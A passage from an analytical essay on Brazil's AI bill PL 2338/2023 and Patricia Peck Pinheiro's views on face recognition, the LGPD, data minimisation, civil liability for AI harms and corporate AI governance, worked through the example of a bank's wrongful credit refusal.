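Gomes presented a revised report three days after Peck testified and another on 27 November, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for 28 November. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December with item VII still in it. The approved text treats face recognition as an excessive risk but has a broad list of exceptions. Transparência Brasil said the list covers all current uses of the technology in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution, and complained that none of the bill's governance rules apply to those exceptions.

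Peck's first remedy failed, because the law would still name the technology. Her second seems to have failed too, since Transparência Brasil described exceptions for public security and prosecution but mentioned none for private security. On that description, a shopping centre would be in much the same position as under the draft she criticised, while the police could go on doing nearly everything they do now.

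The Chamber has not yet voted and may loosen the clause. In late 2025 its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" on face recognition, according to Transparência Brasil. But his example was public security, so his changes might not help the businesses Peck had in mind.

A separate bill on face recognition has reached the Senate from the Chamber. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023), the bill sets general rules for public bodies and operators of essential public services, and was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026. A separate law on face recognition is closer to the sectoral approach that Peck recommended. But going by its official summary, the bill would not cover an ordinary shop, shopping centre or private stadium.

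## How existing law applies: personal data, liability and company use of AI

Pinheiro's case for a short AI statute depends on older laws already covering much of the subject. In June 2022 she wrote that an AI law need not repeat what the LGPD covers, and that it would be reckless to amend other laws at such an early stage. If two laws conflicted, the courts could apply the usual rule that a special law prevails over a general one. The simplest way to test this view is to see how the existing rules would apply to a woman refused a loan by a bank's software.

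### What the LGPD already does

The bank first needs a legal basis for using her data. The LGPD lists ten, including consent and the protection of credit. Protection of credit would normally cover a credit score, but it would not automatically let the bank use the same records to train a marketing chatbot, because that is a different purpose. Data minimisation then limits the bank to the data it needs, which for a loan would include her payment history but not a list of her medicines.

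The LGPD forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Under article 20, a bank customer can request a review of any solely automated decision that affects her interests. The bank must explain its criteria if she asks. If it refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

All these rules already apply to the bank's software, which supports Peck's view. Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) set out the ANPD's official position on the first text of PL 2338/2023 in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) do Projeto*. They noted that data protection authorities in Italy, Spain and Canada were already investigating generative AI applications such as ChatGPT.

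Reusing the LGPD works less well for discrimination. Peck told the Senate in October 2023 that the LGPD already dealt with it, but read literally, the LGPD covers only discriminatory purposes. The AI bill's first text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), defined discrimination by purpose or effect. It also covered indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group without a reasonable and legitimate justification. Machado and colleagues gave the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018 because it penalised women's CVs, a result that probably nobody at Amazon wanted. A court might stretch the LGPD to cover such a case, but a clear rule in the AI law would be safer.

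Article 20 of the LGPD covers only decisions taken *solely* by automated means, so a bank could argue that it does not apply if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal. The bill's first text extended review to recommendations and predictions, but allowed it only where there were relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests. Machado and colleagues warned that setting this higher threshold without mentioning article 20 would create legal uncertainty. Peck's rule for resolving conflicts could make the problem worse, because if the AI law counts as the special law, its higher threshold might replace the LGPD's lower one, and people would lose a right they already have.

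Her submission also quotes a third paragraph of article 20, which would have required a human to carry out the review, as if it were in force. The president vetoed that paragraph in 2019, so a bank may lawfully have one program check another. An AI law that left the matter to the LGPD would therefore not guarantee the human review Pinheiro wanted when a system's decision was biased or conflicted with fundamental rights.

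Machado and colleagues feared that a separate AI regulator could issue rules on explanation and review that competed with the ANPD's, and that both authorities could punish a company for the same conduct. They concluded that the ANPD should be the key authority where AI and personal data meet. The ANPD had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the overlap is real. Peck's 2022 plan for each sector regulator to write its own AI rules would probably have increased the overlap, since both the central bank and the ANPD could have told the woman's bank how to explain a refusal. The bill later made the ANPD coordinator of the national system for regulating AI, which the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) welcomed.

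Using existing law for AI also requires the ANPD to finish regulating the LGPD. In December 2024 the authority approved a regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026 that included AI. ANPD (2025), a technical note summarising responses to a call for contributions on that item, singles out article 20 among the rules the authority has a legal duty to regulate. The ANPD was still gathering views on how article 20, one of the LGPD's most important rules for AI, should work seven years after Congress passed the law.

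### Can data minimisation backfire?

Peck made one exception to her support for the LGPD's approach, because a rule that always required the minimum of data might stop people from protecting themselves. She told the senators in October 2023 that she had been involved in tests to stop AI from passing itself off as a person. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she said that telling AI from a person would take as much data as possible, perhaps even a heartbeat, because AI was not yet copying heartbeats.

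The problem she described is real, because a bank that checks only a customer's face and voice will let in a fraudster who can imitate both. The bank therefore needs another signal. A camera can sometimes detect a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour as blood flows, which makes her example more plausible.

Data minimisation still allows a company to process data that the purpose requires. The LGPD limits processing to the minimum *necessary for its purposes* and requires the data to be relevant, proportionate and not excessive, but it sets no fixed limit on the amount. A bank should confirm a customer's identity by calling her registered number or asking her to turn her head, if those checks work. If they fail against current fakes and a pulse reading works, the reading becomes part of the necessary minimum. The bank could not then keep the recording for years or sell it to a health insurer,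 because neither would help it decide whether the caller was a real person.

A heartbeat linked to a named person would probably count as sensitive data, either as health data or as a biometric identifier, and the LGPD allows fewer grounds for using such data. One of these grounds is preventing fraud and protecting the person's security during identification and authentication in electronic systems. Peck's example is very close to this, so existing law deals with it better than she suggested. Relaxing the AI bill would not have helped her much, since the LGPD would still apply.

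Her argument is stronger when applied to research, because someone building a deepfake detector may need thousands of recordings to find out which signals are useful. Similarly, a bank can hardly check whether its model treats black applicants unfairly without some information about race. In the 2022 submission, Pinheiro argued that larger and more varied data usually give better results, and that a system trained on one group may discriminate against others. She added that a large dataset can still reflect old prejudices, so developers need to sample and correct it.

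Minimisation permits this research too, if the developer can explain why each kind of data might help. But a cautious company may not want to risk having to defend that explanation to the ANPD afterwards. Guidance on detector training and bias tests would help more than an exception to the rule. An exception for anything that protects people from AI would be easy to abuse, because almost any collection of data can be described as a security measure. Forgers may also learn to fake a pulse, in which case millions of customers would have handed over health data for a test that no longer worked.

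### Who pays for harm

Laws on compensation differ mainly in what the victim has to prove. Under fault-based liability, she must show that someone acted carelessly or on purpose. Under strict liability, she only has to show the harm and its cause, though the defendant may still have some defences. Under presumed fault, the defendant pays unless it can prove that it acted properly.

In 2022, Pinheiro wrote that every AI must have someone who answers for it, but she did not choose between liability models. She listed the manufacturer, the owner, the "AI agent", the user and third parties as candidates, with compulsory insurance as a possible addition. She also asked whether the law should recognise an "electronic personality" so that an AI could have duties of its own, but left the question open. She ended by listing gaps in the bills, including the choice of a liability model. Her main condition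 was that the rules not be so costly that they prevent people from developing or using AI.

Peck Pinheiro thought AI makes liability difficult because it is unpredictable. Two copies of the same program can learn different things from different experiences and behave differently. One of her examples is Gaak, a robot at the Magna science centre in England. Researchers left it unsupervised for 15 minutes, and it got out of its arena and into a car park, where a car hit it. She suggested that such unpredictability might even excuse a developer under the theory of development risk, the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product was released.

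The example supports little of this. If Gaak had injured someone, a court could have asked the ordinary question of whether the researchers should have left it unattended with a way out. A developer that cannot predict a particular mistake may still know that its system will make some, and it can test for them, limit the system's use or buy insurance. The Consumer Code does not list development risk among its defences. Pinheiro also cites article 24 of the European Commission's draft AI regulation as a rule on responsibility, but that article only requires the manufacturer to make the product comply with the regulation and does not specify who compensates a victim.

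The jurists who received her submission did make a choice, and the Senate later replaced it:

| Text | When someone must pay |
|---|---|
| Civil Code | Normally only if they were at fault. Liability is strict where a statute says so, or where the activity is by nature risky for others |
| Consumer Code | Liability is strict for defective products and services. The supplier can escape by proving that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame |
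| LGPD | When a breach of data protection law causes harm. Those who process the data can escape by proving that they did not do the processing, did not break the law, or that the victim or a third party was solely to blame |
| PL 2338/2023, first text | Liability is strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and fault is presumed for the rest. Consumer cases stay under the Consumer Code |
| PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it | The Consumer Code governs consumer cases, and the Civil Code and special laws govern the rest. The judge considers the system's autonomy and risk, and shifts the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or the system makes proof too difficult |

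### A wrongful credit refusal

Suppose the bank refused the woman's loan because a credit bureau had recorded someone else's unpaid debt under her name, and she then lost the deposit on a flat. Under the Civil Code's basic rule, she would have to prove carelessness, for instance that the bank ignored an earlier complaint. The bank would hold most of the evidence. She could argue that automated scoring is a risky activity, which would make the bank strictly liable, but a judge might disagree.

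The Consumer Code is much better for her. She would need to show her loss and its connection to the refusal, and the bank would then have to prove one of the defences. It would probably blame the bureau, but would struggle to show that the bureau alone was at fault because the bank chose to rely on its data. She would not win merely because a machine made the decision, since a bank has no general duty to lend. The Superior Court of Justice similarly held in 2014 that a refusal based on wrong or outdated data can justify damages, but a low score in itself does not.

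The LGPD also lets the consumer have the false debt corrected, ask for an explanation and request a review. She can claim compensation if the bank or bureau broke the law, for instance by failing to keep accurate data. Lawyers disagree about whether the LGPD creates strict liability or presumed fault, but this matters less for consumers because the LGPD leaves consumer relations under the Consumer Code.

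The bill's first text classed the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which made liability for it strict. Peck Pinheiro had wanted it one risk level lower, arguing in 2022 that a decision about how much to lend does not belong at the same level as one about how long someone spends in prison. Gomes's 2024 draft left credit out of the high-risk list, and that July CGI.br (2024) listed the omission among the bill's disputed points.

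For the woman in this example, the change would make little difference to compensation, because the Consumer Code protects her under either text. The Senate's new liability rules matter more for a small company that wants a loan for working capital. Courts often do not treat such a borrower as a consumer, and the LGPD protects only natural persons. The first text's high-risk entry on credit also covered only natural persons, so the bank would have been presumed at fault unless it proved that it acted properly. Under the text the Senate passed, the company would have to rely on the Civil Code and on whether the judge shifted the burden of proof. That is harder to predict, even though the bill's critics often asked for legal certainty.

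### Are the existing codes enough?

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro of Talisman IA argued at the July 2024 hearing that the best approach already existed. He said the Civil Code makes a company repair the damage its model causes, and the Consumer Code also reverses the burden of proof when the company sells directly to consumers. He compared AI to computers, saying that the law punishes people who misuse a computer but does not dictate how researchers design the next generation, according to the Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

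He also objected to the bill's fines of 50 million reais or 2% of a company's revenue, whichever was greater. He said engineers would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work, but gave no source for that figure. He has a direct interest in the credit example because his company sells AI tools that read documents and speed up lending.

He is largely right about compensation. The existing codes already give the refused borrower a good claim, and the Senate's final text mostly refers victims back to those codes. But compensation only works if people know they have been harmed and think it worth suing. If a bank's model wrongly refuses 1% of 200,000 applicants, and each of those 2,000 people pays 300 reais more to borrow elsewhere, together they lose 600,000 reais. Most would never learn that the model had made a mistake, and hardly anyone would go to court over 300 reais.

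Requiring companies to test their systems and keep records could prevent some of these errors and would give victims of the rest some evidence. These duties cost startups money, which is a reason to adjust them to the risk and perhaps to the company's size. The codes cannot replace these duties, because courts usually act after the damage is done.

Peck's position is less consistent than Costa-Ribeiro's. She relies on existing law when she argues for a short statute, but in 2022 she wrote that current laws did not yet cover questions such as who should answer for an accident with a self-driving car. The Civil and Consumer Codes already cover more of that question than she allowed, and applying them in detail would have strengthened her thesis that digital law runs through every branch of law. She still went further than Costa-Ribeiro by calling for duties that apply before any harm occurs.

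### Her advice to companies

The fullest advice to companies under her name is in the same submission, which dates from June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. It therefore covers AI in general, though much of it also applies to generative AI.

Pinheiro recommended that every institution involved in AI projects set up a committee on ethics and algorithmic transparency. Her reason was that bias can enter a system at three points. The data may reflect past discrimination, the developers may share the same blind spots, and users may later teach the system their own prejudices. A committee drawn entirely from the development team would miss those shared blind spots, so it needs outside members. A company that buys a finished language model has little control over its original training data, but it can test how the model treats different groups before using it on customers.

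She also wanted written policies that assign responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, and tests that give repeatable results. A generative AI chatbot may answer the same question in different words each time, so a bank could test repeatability by asking it the same 500 questions every month and checking whether the share of wrong answers stays low.

She argued that the law should require companies to have an AI governance programme, as the LGPD does for privacy, but should not prescribe the documents. Machado and colleagues drew a similar parallel between the provisions on codes of conduct in the bill's first text and the LGPD's rules on good practice. Letting companies choose their own documents suits small businesses. But the submission also cites research showing that developers generally ignore ethical codes unless someone can enforce them, and a programme with no required content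 could easily go unused. To prevent this, she proposed inspection, together with internal and external audits. External auditors would have to show independence and technical knowledge, and the law would list some minimum points for them to check.

Pinheiro distinguished two kinds of impact assessment for higher-risk systems, one for ethics and transparency and the other for personal data. Machado and colleagues agreed that systems such as face recognition and health applications would need both. A company could reasonably prepare them together, since both describe the system, identify its risks and set out ways to reduce them. Pinheiro added that an assessment should lead to changes, including staff training. For example, a doctor who uses AI needs to know how the system arrives at its advice and where that advice is weak.

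On human review, she distinguished supervised autonomy, in which a person can always take over, from a rule requiring a person to intervene every time. She preferred supervised autonomy because constant intervention would stop AI from becoming more autonomous. A bank's chatbot, for example, could answer routine questions alone and refer disputed refusals to an employee. This works only if the employee has the time and authority to overturn them.

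Pinheiro explains that a trade secret needs no registration, but its owner must take suitable steps to keep it secret. A company should therefore stop its staff from pasting source code or client files into an outside chatbot unless the provider has agreed to keep them confidential. On copyright, she notes only the debate over whether a machine's work can meet the originality requirement, so her submission is little help to a company that wants to know whether it owns what a chatbot writes.

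She was inconsistent about synthetic images, audio and video. One passage of the submission places systems that generate or manipulate such content in the "mitigated" band, which needs no sector rules. Another treats systems that falsify content as higher-risk and needing specific disclosure duties. By October 2023 she was warning the Senate about deepfake fraud, which fits the second passage better. A company can avoid this inconsistency by judging each system by its use. A synthetic voice that reads out opening hours needs little more than a label, but one that imitates a named executive needs that person's permission and a way for listeners to check who is really speaking.
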